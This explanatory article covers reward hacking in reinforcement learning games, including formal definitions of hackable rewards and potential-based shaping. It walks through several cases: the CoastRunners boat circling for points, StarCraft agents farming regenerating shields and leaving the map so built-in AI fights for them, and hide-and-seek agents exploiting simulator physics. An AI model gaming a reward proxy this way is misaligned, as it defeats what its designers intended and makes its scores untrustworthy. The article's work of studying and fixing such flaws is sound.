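# How learned agents exploit reward loopholes in competitive games and races

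## What counts as a loophole in a competitive game

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a number that scores its behaviour. It has produced programs that beat the best human players of several board and video games, but also programs that earn high scores in ways their designers never meant to reward. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and the flaw that permits it is a loophole. Loopholes are harder to identify in competitive games, because a tactic that looks unfair can be good play and a winning tactic can break the rules.

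### How an agent learns to race

The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes their interaction as a loop in which the environment presents a state, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Suppose the environment is a simulated circuit with ten gates, and the agent drives one of two cars over a single lap. The state might hold both cars' positions and speeds. The actions are steering, throttle and brake, and the reward is a number that the designer's code computes at every time step. The agent's policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, which often outputs a set of probabilities from which the program draws the action.

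Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole race, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is part of what the designer asks for, just as the reward is. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for crossing the finish line first, and the simulator takes ten steps a second, then with γ = 0.99 a win after 20 seconds adds about 0.13 to the return and a win after 30 seconds about 0.05. Speed therefore matters even without a separate reward for it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the effect of γ with a toy corridor that has a goal at one end. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so over most of the corridor no action looks better than any other. At γ = 1 a step away from the goal is worth as much as a step towards it, since the agent can get there eventually either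 way. At γ = 0.9 the shortest path has the highest return.

At first the policy is close to random and the car mostly hits things. The learning algorithm runs many races, compares the returns, and changes the network to make actions that preceded higher returns more likely. Nobody gives the car the right steering angle, the way an image classifier is given the right answer for each training photograph. The agent has to try actions of uncertain value, and some of them end badly. Bista points out that a real drone cannot crash thousands of times to learn. Designers therefore mostly train in simulators, which may contain mistakes of their own.

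### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and self-play

A reward of 1 for winning and 0 for everything else is sparse. It matches the designer's aim exactly but is hard to learn from. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that every failed attempt gets the same total reward, so the agent cannot tell which came closer to success, and that even after a success the algorithm must work out which of several hundred actions deserve the credit. A dense reward gives the agent feedback at nearly every step. In racing, the obvious choice is a progress reward equal to the distance gained along the track, which gives a car that reaches gate six more reward than one that reaches gate two.

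Adding rewards for intermediate behaviour, known as reward shaping, can change which policy is best, although one mathematical form, potential-based shaping, provably avoids this. In Murphy's example, a football agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win the match. Designers sometimes have little choice but to take this risk. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results told largely by the researchers involved, describes one such case in NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the depths and carry it back to the surface. Success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for success learns nothing. Designers therefore commonly train agents on the game's own score, which also rises when the player kills monsters and collects gold. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring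 agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, and none retrieved the amulet.

An agent learning a competitive game also needs an opponent. In self-play, it trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Self-play can make a sparse reward workable, although the evidence suggests that this takes a lot of computing. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that reached superhuman play on a win-or-loss reward alone, in self-play games of about 730 turns. In a smaller controlled comparison, agents with a shaped reward led by 150 points after a day of training on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, and by 90 after two days. A 150-point lead corresponds to winning roughly 70% of the available points in play. The team that built an earlier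 Generals.io agent had reported that without shaping, self-play settled on an overly aggressive strategy that other players could exploit, and their shaped agent beat the unshaped one in 71.9% of games. A sparse reward keeps the designer's aim intact, but it does not ensure that training produces strong play.

### What opponents change

When a car is alone on the circuit, the best policy is the one that produces the fastest lap. With a rival on the track, the best policy depends on what the rival does. For example, taking the inside of every corner works against a rival that leaves it open, but causes a collision with one that defends it. The rival may be learning too. Dharna and colleagues note that each agent's improvement then changes the best strategy for the others, so a policy can stop being good without changing.

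The relationship between the two sides' rewards also matters. If the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, the game is zero-sum. One side's gain is the other's loss, so neither has any reason to avoid harming the other. If the designer also penalizes both cars for a crash, or rewards both for a fast time, the rewards no longer cancel. The game is then general-sum, and there are outcomes both sides would rather avoid.

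The game of Chicken illustrates this, and Murphy's payoffs for it apply easily to two cars converging on one corner. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival holds its line | Rival gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent holds its line** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Agent gives way** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The agent does best to hold its line and collect 7 if its rival always gives way, and to give way and collect 2 if its rival never does. The total is largest when both give way, but this is unstable because either car could raise its payoff from 6 to 7 by holding its line. The stable outcomes are Nash equilibria, pairs of policies where neither side gains by changing its own policy alone. In two of them, one car always yields to the other. In the third, each car holds its line one time in three, for an average payoff of about 4.67, and the two collide in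 one meeting out of nine. Collisions at that rate follow from the payoffs and the lack of any means of coordination, even without malice or a fault in the simulator. If a neutral party tells each car whether to yield, and never tells both to hold their line, they can average 5 each without crashing, and neither gains by disobeying. A right-of-way rule in racing serves a similar purpose.

Agents' behavior depends on the training method as well as the payoffs. Dharna and colleagues recount that independently trained agents continually betrayed each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray in every round. With the same rewards, agents trained with LOLA, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions change what its opponent learns, arrived at tit-for-tat, cooperating first and retaliating only against betrayal.

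### Four behaviours that people call cheating

People use the word "cheating" for at least four things a racing agent might do, which have different causes and need different fixes.

One kind of loophole is a flawed reward that an agent can collect repeatedly. If a car earns a point every time it crosses the first gate, it can keep scoring by driving back and forth through that gate, much as the boat in the video game CoastRunners circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race. The simulator works as intended here, but the designer rewarded the wrong behavior.

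An agent that exploits a simulator bug may have a sound reward. Suppose the designer rewards only winning, and the car wins by passing through a barrier at an angle where the collision code fails, which puts it three gates ahead. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from faulty environments by their remedy, since a flawed reward generally needs replacing and a faulty environment needs repairing. They also acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together define the task. A designer could stop the car from farming gate one by rewarding each gate only once, or by having the gate close behind the car.

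An agent can exploit an opponent's weakness even when the game has no flaw. If a rival brakes whenever another car swings towards it, an agent that feints at every corner is racing well. The poker program Libratus, which defeated top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars into a pot of one or two hundred. Good players had long ignored such bets because bad players made them for no reason. The professionals struggled to respond, and many have since adopted the tactic. This kind of success is a concern only if the designer wanted general skill and the agent has learned a trick that works on one opponent.

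Fouling means breaking a rule of the sport or a norm of sportsmanship, as when the car rams its rival off the track at the last corner. A human driver already knows that this is forbidden, but the agent is bound only by what the designer coded. If neither the reward nor the simulator includes the rule, ramming is just another way to finish first. The foul then exposes a loophole, in that the training lacks a rule the sport has.

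A legal block is not a loophole, though it can look like a foul to spectators. The leading car moves to the inside before the corner, which makes the follower take the longer way round and keeps the leader in front. This may slow the leader a little, and it would gain nothing under a reward for progress alone. But the purpose of a race is to finish first, and racing rules generally allow the car in front to choose its line within limits. A designer who rewards winning is therefore rewarding tactics like this one, and if they make the race dull, the problem lies in the rules of the sport.

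In each of these uses, "cheating" means departing from the designer's intent or the rules of the sport. It does not imply that the agent knows it is doing wrong. Dharna and colleagues write that the NetHack agents that camped on the early levels "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". The same is true of the imaginary car, whose policy takes in positions and speeds but no information about what the designer wanted or what a steward would penalise.

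### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea of a flawed reward an exact form. They consider two reward functions in the same environment: a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which training actually uses. Write J(π) for the return that policy π earns on average. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. In symbols, R₁ and R₂ are hackable relative to an environment and a set of policies Π if some π and π′ in Π satisfy

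J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. A tie under either reward does not count against them.

The race can serve as an example, with invented numbers and no discounting. The proxy reward is 1 each time the car passes any gate. The true reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the race ends when the first car finishes its lap.

| Policy | Average proxy return (gate crossings) | Average true return (share of races won) |
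|---|---|---|
| A: drives a cautious lap | 8 | 0.1 |
| B: drives a fast lap | 9 | 0.6 |
| C: shuttles through gate one | 20 | 0 |

From best to worst, the true reward ranks the policies B, A, C, while the proxy ranks them C, B, A. Setting π = B and π′ = C satisfies the definition, since the proxy return rises from 9 to 20 while the share of wins falls from 0.6 to 0. The two rewards agree on the order of A and B, so the proxy would be unhackable if those were the only policies available. A designer who watched training move from A to B would see both numbers improve and might reasonably trust the proxy until the agent discovered C. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments with this pattern, in which true reward rises with the proxy and then suddenly collapses. Rewarding each gate only once would cut C's proxy return to 1 and make the two rankings agree.

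Roughly, a proxy can leave things out without becoming hackable as long as everything omitted is worth no more in total than any single thing that remains. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen (1 against 0), while the owner prefers the bedroom and kitchen (2 against 1).

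According to the main theorem, if the set of policies includes every way of mixing actions with different probabilities, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because the expected return is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small shift in those frequencies will raise one and lower the other. For a finite set of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, apart from degenerate cases.

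Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training is very unlikely to reach that pair, and a hackable reward may never be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the cautious car A is the base, C is clearly hacking, but a policy that wins three races in ten is not, even if the proxy ranks better policies below it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions, and it is probably the more practical one for judging an agent that already exists.

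Neither definition deals directly with the faulty barrier, where the reward is right but the simulated world is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) covers that case by keeping the reward fixed and comparing two transition models, which describe what happens after each action. The models are exploitable if policy π scores higher than π′ under one model and lower under the other. For example, driving at the barrier scores higher than going round it if the simulated barrier has a hole, but lower if the barrier is solid. Any such conflict between models can also be expressed as a conflict between two rewards, but not every conflict between rewards can be expressed as one between models. The reassuring result for finite lists of policies has no counterpart for transition models.

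## CoastRunners: a boat that scored points instead of finishing the race

In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent that learned to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners instead of finishing the race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward getting around the course. OpenAI wrote that most people understand the goal as finishing quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. Its researchers assumed that the score would reflect this informal goal, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

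The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its circuit to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent more than human players.

Anyone who watched the agent play could see that it did not race better than people, even though its scores alone suggested that it did. OpenAI's Universe software made it possible to watch the agent during training. Universe let a program play ordinary computer games by reading the pixels on the screen and sending keystrokes and mouse movements.

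Accounts differ on what kind of game CoastRunners was. Dharna and colleagues call it an Atari game and place it in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari 2600 games for testing agents. OpenAI's post mentions Universe, but not Atari or the Arcade Learning Environment. The announcement of that software, *Universe* (2016), lists the Atari collection separately from a set of 1,000 Flash games, which run in a web browser, and reports successful training on several racing games from the Flash set. CoastRunners was probably one of these racing games, though the announcement does not name it.

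The difference affects what the designers could easily have rewarded. In Atari games, researchers could read the criteria for success from the game's memory. Flash games stored this information in too many different ways, so OpenAI used a neural network to read the score off the screen. If CoastRunners was a Flash game, the score was the only reward already available, and rewarding progress round the course would have required building something to track the boat.

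### Why circling pays better than racing

More training would not necessarily have cured the boat of circling, because with the score as its reward, circling was the better policy. Suppose a loop pays r points every k steps, starting now. With a discount factor γ, its return is

r + γ^k r + γ^(2k) r + … = r/(1 − γ^k).

OpenAI's post gives no timings or discount factor, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 per step and the boat collects all three points at once every 50 steps. Circling forever is then worth about 7.6. A course with 15 one-point targets, also 50 steps apart, is worth only about 2.5, since later points count for little after discounting. If the designer added a bonus for finishing at step 750, it would have to be about 9,500 points to make up the difference of 5.1, because each point at that step adds only about 0.0005 to the return.

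A higher discount factor makes the finish count for more, but it also raises the value of circling forever.

| Discount factor γ | Return from circling | Return from the course | Finish bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.6 | 2.5 | about 9,500 |
| 0.999 | 61.5 | 10.8 | about 107 |
| 0.9999 | 601.5 | 14.5 | about 633 |

With the best choice of discount factor, γ close to 0.9985, the smallest bonus that works is about 99 points, which is still more than six times the value of all the targets on the course. A time limit lowers the required bonus further. If every race stopped at step 750 with no discounting, the loop would earn 45 points and the course 15, so a bonus of just over 30 would be enough.

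The layout of the course matters as much as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the track had no lagoon. The formula supports this. With one target in the lagoon instead of three, and γ at 0.99, a finish bonus of about 2.5 points would be worth as much as the loop. A designer who read only the scoring rule could not tell whether the game needed a bonus of 3 or of 10,000. The same arithmetic applies wherever a game replaces what the agent destroys, as with the regenerating shields that StarCraft agents learned to farm.

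### A shaping reward that no loop can farm

Researchers had met this problem well before CoastRunners. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

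Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a bicycle on a row of four positions with a goal at the end. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. If it does this for long enough, it earns more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

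The slides explain the remedy that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state, for example a higher number to states nearer the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting, a step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, the same as before the designer added anything.

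With discounting, the argument rests on a sum in which the middle terms cancel, known as a telescoping sum. Over three steps the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so after N steps only γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the game never ends, and if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking. The original and shaped rewards are therefore unhackable even under the strict definition of Skalse and colleagues.

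When the reward comes from a potential Φ, an agent gains nothing by looping rather than taking any other route. One lap of k steps that starts and ends in state s adds (γ^k − 1)Φ(s), and repeating it forever adds −Φ(s), the same as every other endless route from s. In CoastRunners, however, each time the boat returns to the same place, the targets have reappeared and it has three more points, so no potential can produce this reward.

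One experiment in the 1999 paper suggests how a designer might reward targets safely. An agent on a grid had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The state recorded how many flags the agent had, and the potential rose with that number, so each flag raised the potential only once, even if the agent crossed the same square again. A potential for CoastRunners could likewise count each target only once.

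The theorem covers which policy is best, not how quickly the agent will learn it. Klassen notes that the best achievable return from each state would make an ideal potential, but a designer who knew those returns would have little need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit also depends on the task's own rewards and on the agent's initial estimates of each action's value. Adding a constant to the potential can improve learning without changing the preferences it encodes.

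### What happens at the end of a race

Most races end, so the term γ^N Φ(s_N) does not vanish. Because the agent's actions help determine where the race ends, this term can change which policy is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible end states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first brings 100 + 10γ and entering the second brings 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.1), as practically every discount factor in use does.

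Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends. Suppose the potential is the distance a boat has covered, and a crash ends the run. Without the correction, a boat that crashes at 600 metres keeps more shaping reward than one that crashes at 200. With it, the last step cancels the shaping reward the boat has earned for its progress. A boat that finishes also loses its shaping reward, but it keeps the reward for finishing, which is the one the designer cares about.

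The correction also applies when the simulator stops a run after a fixed number of steps. The boat's position at that point counts as an end state for that run, though the same position can keep its usual potential in runs that continue. Giving all end states the same non-zero potential is safe only without discounting. With discounting, the amount left over in the total reward depends on when the run ends, which gives the agent a reason to hurry or delay.

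### The plain progress reward

The progress reward described earlier is simpler. If d is the distance left to the next gate or the finish, the agent receives d before the step minus d after it. This is potential-based shaping with Φ = −d, but without the factor γ. Grześ lists this form among those that do not guarantee an unchanged policy when γ is below 1.

Without discounting, the missing factor makes no difference. The rewards telescope to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, and a boat that returns to its starting point has earned nothing. With discounting, a boat can earn a little by moving forward and back. If it alternates between a step forward of length δ and an equal step back, its return is

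δ − γδ + γ²δ − γ³δ + … = δ/(1 + γ),

or about half of δ when γ is 0.99. If the designer had paid for forward steps and ignored backward ones, as Randløv and Alstrøm first did with their bicycle, the same movement would earn δ/(1 − γ²), or about 50δ. Charging for the way back cuts the proceeds by a factor of 100. It also makes the movement pointless, since a boat that goes forward by δ and then stops earns the full δ.

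The same algebra limits what an agent can earn from a plain progress reward. If the run never ends, the return is a weighted average of the agent's distance ahead of its start after each step, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. An average cannot exceed its largest entry, so the return cannot exceed the furthest distance ahead that the agent reaches, however it moves.

The weighting also gives the agent a reason to get ahead early, whether or not this helps it win. In open water this is usually harmless and often what the designer wants. It can conflict with winning when the better plan begins with a slower line. Progress rewards can fail more seriously around obstacles, as the two-drone races show.

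### Shaping when several agents learn

The 1999 theorem covers a single agent. With several learners, the natural goal is to preserve the set of Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping does this, no matter how many of the agents receive it. The proof holds the other agents' policies fixed and applies the telescoping sum to the remaining agent. Shaping shifts the return of each of that agent's policies by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so its best reply to the others doesn't change. This holds for each agent, so the set of equilibria stays the same.

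Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) reached the same result independently. Grześ reports that they also allowed each agent to have its own potential, so two racers can each receive shaping for their own progress, and showed that the potential-based form is necessary as well as sufficient. Any other kind of added reward changes the equilibria in some games.

Preserving the equilibria does not determine which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents gain 10 if they then pick the same action and lose 10 if they do not. Matching and playing safe are both equilibria, but failing to match is not, because the first agent could do better by choosing the safe branch. The researchers ran each version 100 times, with 100,000 rounds per run.

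| Extra reward | Where the agents ended up |
|---|---|
| None | Matching, for 10, about 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | Matching, 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours failing to match | The safe branch, for 9 |
| Plain bonuses, the largest for failing to match | Failing to match, for −10 |

In the third row, a badly chosen potential drew the agents away from the best outcome, which the theorem does not rule out. But as the theorem guarantees, it could not make them settle on an outcome that was not already an equilibrium. The plain bonuses could, because they gave 30 points for failing to match, which turned a loss of 10 into a gain of 20 and made failing better than matching. Similarly, in the game of Chicken between two cars, a potential could affect which car learns to give way, but it could not create a new stable outcome.

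The condition on end states applies here too. Grześ stopped the same game after two moves and gave a large potential to the state in which the agents have failed to match. Because the game ended there, the agents never had to give the potential back, and failing to match became an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the earlier proofs also require each state's potential to stay fixed, which would rule out adjusting it during training. Grześ reports that their later work allows potentials to change under fairly mild conditions.

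### When the base reward is wrong

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, even when the original reward favours the wrong behaviour. Suppose OpenAI had kept the CoastRunners score as its reward and added a perfectly constructed potential for progress round the course. In the invented example, the returns from circling and from racing would both have changed by −Φ(s₀), so circling would still have led by 5.1 points, however large the potential. The agent might have spent more of its early training on the course, but the best policy would still have been to go back to the lagoon.

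Whether shaping could have fixed the boat's behavior therefore depends on what the original reward was. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, uses CoastRunners as an example of badly designed shaping. In that account, the goal was to finish as quickly as possible, and the agent received a shaping reward for hitting targets along the way. If so, a potential-based version of that reward would have left finishing as the best policy. OpenAI describes the targets as the game's own scoring system, which would mean there was no separate reward for finishing to preserve. OpenAI's account is first-hand, and it makes the case a clearer example of a wrong base reward than of bad shaping.

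The direct fix would be to reward finishing the race and use progress as the potential. This gives the agent frequent feedback while the finish determines which policy is best. But the designer must first realise that the score and the goal differ, which may not be obvious until an agent exploits the difference. A weaker learner might never have mastered the timing in the lagoon and might have gone round the course instead, leaving the flaw undiscovered. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm can find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so a correct specification matters more as algorithms improve.

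In its post, OpenAI proposes three ways to avoid relying entirely on a hand-written reward. An agent could imitate human players, the vast majority of whom try to complete the course. People could also rate the agent's runs, and OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. Finally, an agent could train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward from them, which would probably favour finishing because racing games usually do. OpenAI offers these as research directions and doesn't report testing them on CoastRunners or retraining the boat with a different reward. It also warns that a reward inferred from games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might lead an agent to treat leaving the road as a minor matter where the stakes are much higher.

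## StarCraft battles and hide-and-seek: exploiting how the game is built

The boat in CoastRunners scored by hitting targets that kept reappearing. Agents trained on small StarCraft battles similarly scored by repeatedly damaging enemy shields, which grow back. They also learned to leave the battlefield and let another program fight for them, and agents playing hide-and-seek learned to ride on boxes and push ramps through walls. The shield exploit relied on a flaw in the reward. In the other exploits, the reward matched the aim of the game, but the agents took advantage of flaws in how the designers had built the game.

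### Points for damage

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players raise armies and fight in real time. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses only the fighting, in a set of 14 small battles, known as SMAC, for testing teams of learning agents. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what lies within a fixed distance of it. The enemy army follows a script built into the game and does not learn. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The researchers measure success by the share of battles won.

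SMAC offers a sparse reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but its default reward is dense. According to *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (2022), a team earns one point for each point of damage to the enemy, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, all scaled so that it can earn about 20 per battle.

Units of the Protoss race have a shield that attackers must destroy before they can damage the unit's health. The shield grows back if nobody hits the unit for a while. The reward counted damage to shields like any other damage. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents stopped killing Protoss enemies when they had the chance, and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again.

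One SMAC battle shows how much this can add to the return. Three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight hand to hand. Each Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 points of shield. According to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022), a Stalker's shot does 13 points of damage to a shield and 12 to a Zealot's health, so four hits bring down a shield, and shooting at shields earns slightly more reward per shot than shooting at health. If nothing recovers, the team can earn 750 points for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for the win. This total of 1,000 is divided by 50 to give a maximum return of 20. Each time a shield fully recovers, the team can earn another 50 points for damage, which adds 1 point to the scaled return.

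Suppose the team has killed four Zealots and can choose what to do with the fifth. The undiscounted returns for the whole battle are as follows.

| What the team does with the last Zealot | Return if all damage pays | Return if recovery costs points |
|---|---|---|
| Kills it straight away | 20 | 20 |
| Lets its shield recover ten times, then kills it | 30 | 20 |
| Lets its shield recover ten times, then runs out of time | 23.8 | 13.8 |

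In the bottom row, the team loses the battle but earns more under the default reward than it would for a quick win. Seven recoveries are enough for this to happen. The team earns the most reward by keeping the Zealot alive until just before the time limit and then killing it, but it loses the battle if it waits slightly too long.

Discounting makes the trick less attractive, because waiting also delays the win. Once the last Zealot's shield is down, finishing the battle immediately is worth about 6.2. Waiting for one more full shield raises this to 7.2 before discounting. With γ at 0.99, the value Samvelyan and colleagues used, the wait is worthwhile only if it lasts at most 14 steps. At 0.999 it can last 149. If all five Zealots are alive and their shields recover together, a wait of up to 28 steps is worthwhile even at 0.99. The Stalkers have to spend much of this battle out of contact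 anyway, because Zealots beat them at close range. They can win only by repeatedly shooting and retreating, and shields can recover during the retreats.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the exploit in this battle. Agents trained with its algorithm, MA-Trace, won almost every time after a short training period. Later their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable, apparently because they had learned to keep enemies alive. The win rate would fall in this way if teams waited too long to finish off the enemy and ran out of time.

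### Fixing the damage reward

Dharna and colleagues write that SMAC's designers patched the shield exploit, but don't say how. The MA-Trace result came two years after SMAC's release, which suggests the patch was incomplete or missing from the version other researchers used.

The right-hand column of the table shows one fix. If the team loses a point for every point of shield that recovers, a full cycle earns nothing, just as penalizing the bicycle for riding back removes the gain from riding in circles. *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library with a simplified version of these battles, instead replaces the shields with extra health, on the grounds that shields need ten seconds out of combat to recharge and are unlikely to do so during one short fight. That may be true of most SMAC battles, but against the five Zealots the Stalkers have to keep retreating for at least 100 steps.

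Removing the shields does not close the loophole if enemies can recover health another way. In one SMAC battle, the enemy army includes a Medivac, a unit that heals others. If the reward counts all damage to health, agents could in principle leave the Medivac alive and keep removing the health it restores. Subtracting reward for every point of health or shields an enemy recovers would rule out both exploits.

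### Leaving the battlefield

Jakob Foerster, another member of the SMAC team, described a different exploit to Dharna and colleagues. In experiments without reward shaping, rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft II's own game-playing program, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", then took back control and fought the battle for them.

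The agents did not need to know about this arrangement. Running far enough in one direction won more often than clumsy fighting, so training reinforced running.

Comparing the return with the win rate reveals shield farming, but it probably would not have revealed this problem. Without shaping, the reward comes from winning, and the team did win more often. The researchers found the problem only by watching the battles.

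They fixed it by changing the logic at the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over. This removed the benefit of leaving the area, which a penalty would have had to outweigh. StarCraft units also normally fire back on their own when attacked, and SMAC switches off this smaller form of help for the agents' units.

Dharna and colleagues present this exploit as happening after the shield patch, as if agents had switched to a new loophole once the first was closed. Foerster, however, places it in the "first experiments", when agents got no reward for damaging shields. His account is first-hand, so the two exploits probably arose separately. They still show why one patch may not be enough. The sparse reward that removes the incentive to farm shields left the gap at the boundary open, and closing that gap would not stop shield farming.

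SMAC had one more weakness, though few people would call exploiting it cheating. Each battle always began with the same units in the same places, and the enemy's script sent them to a fixed location, attacking whatever they met on the way. A team could therefore win some battles by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. *SMACv2* (2022) reports that policies that see only the current time step have non-trivial win rates in many battles. To prevent this, it randomises the units and their starting positions for each battle.

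### Hide-and-seek as an arms race

In hide-and-seek, the opponents were learning too. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated play area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

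At each step, the hiders receive a reward of 1 if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward. A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 40%, the seekers cannot move and neither team receives a reward. Agents receive no reward for using boxes or ramps.

An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square receives a reward of −10. A hider can earn at most 144 points in the scored steps, so a single 10-point penalty would not deter one that could stay hidden outside for the rest of the game. If the penalty applies at every step, as the other rewards do, the hider loses a net 9 points for each step it stays hidden outside.

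Over hundreds of millions of games, each team's new strategy gave the other a reason to find an answer.

| Strategy | Team | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building forts out of boxes and locking them | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Moving a ramp to the fort and jumping in | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the play area | Hiders | About 110 million |
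| Riding to the fort on top of a box | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building a fort | Hiders | After box riding |

These figures are approximate. Baker and colleagues also give a more exact count for the standard model, which took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, before the hiders learned to lock the ramps. The researchers expected the sequence to end there, because the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool.

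About 270 million games later, the seekers found another way in, which the researchers call box surfing. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, gets onto the box and rides it to the fort. This works because a movement action in the simulator applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not it is on the ground. If the agent is gripping the box beneath it, the box moves too. A person standing on a box could not move it like this, because they would have nothing outside the box to push against.

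### Which tricks counted as strategy

OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, wrote in its post on the project that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. A summary by Packt Hub, a technology website, lists three examples besides box surfing. Hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. They also removed ramps from the play area. According to Dharna and colleagues, they did this by pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall. Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp and launched themselves upward.

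Accounts differ on how common the endless running was. According to Packt Hub's summary, it happened "in rare cases" when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues write that in the first versions, which had no boundary, the hiders would always win this way. They may be describing different versions of the environment, since Baker and colleagues found that the choice of strategy depended on its layout. With one agent per team and no walls, hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields, and training did not go beyond two stages. To stop the endless running, the designers walled in the play area and added the penalty for leaving it.

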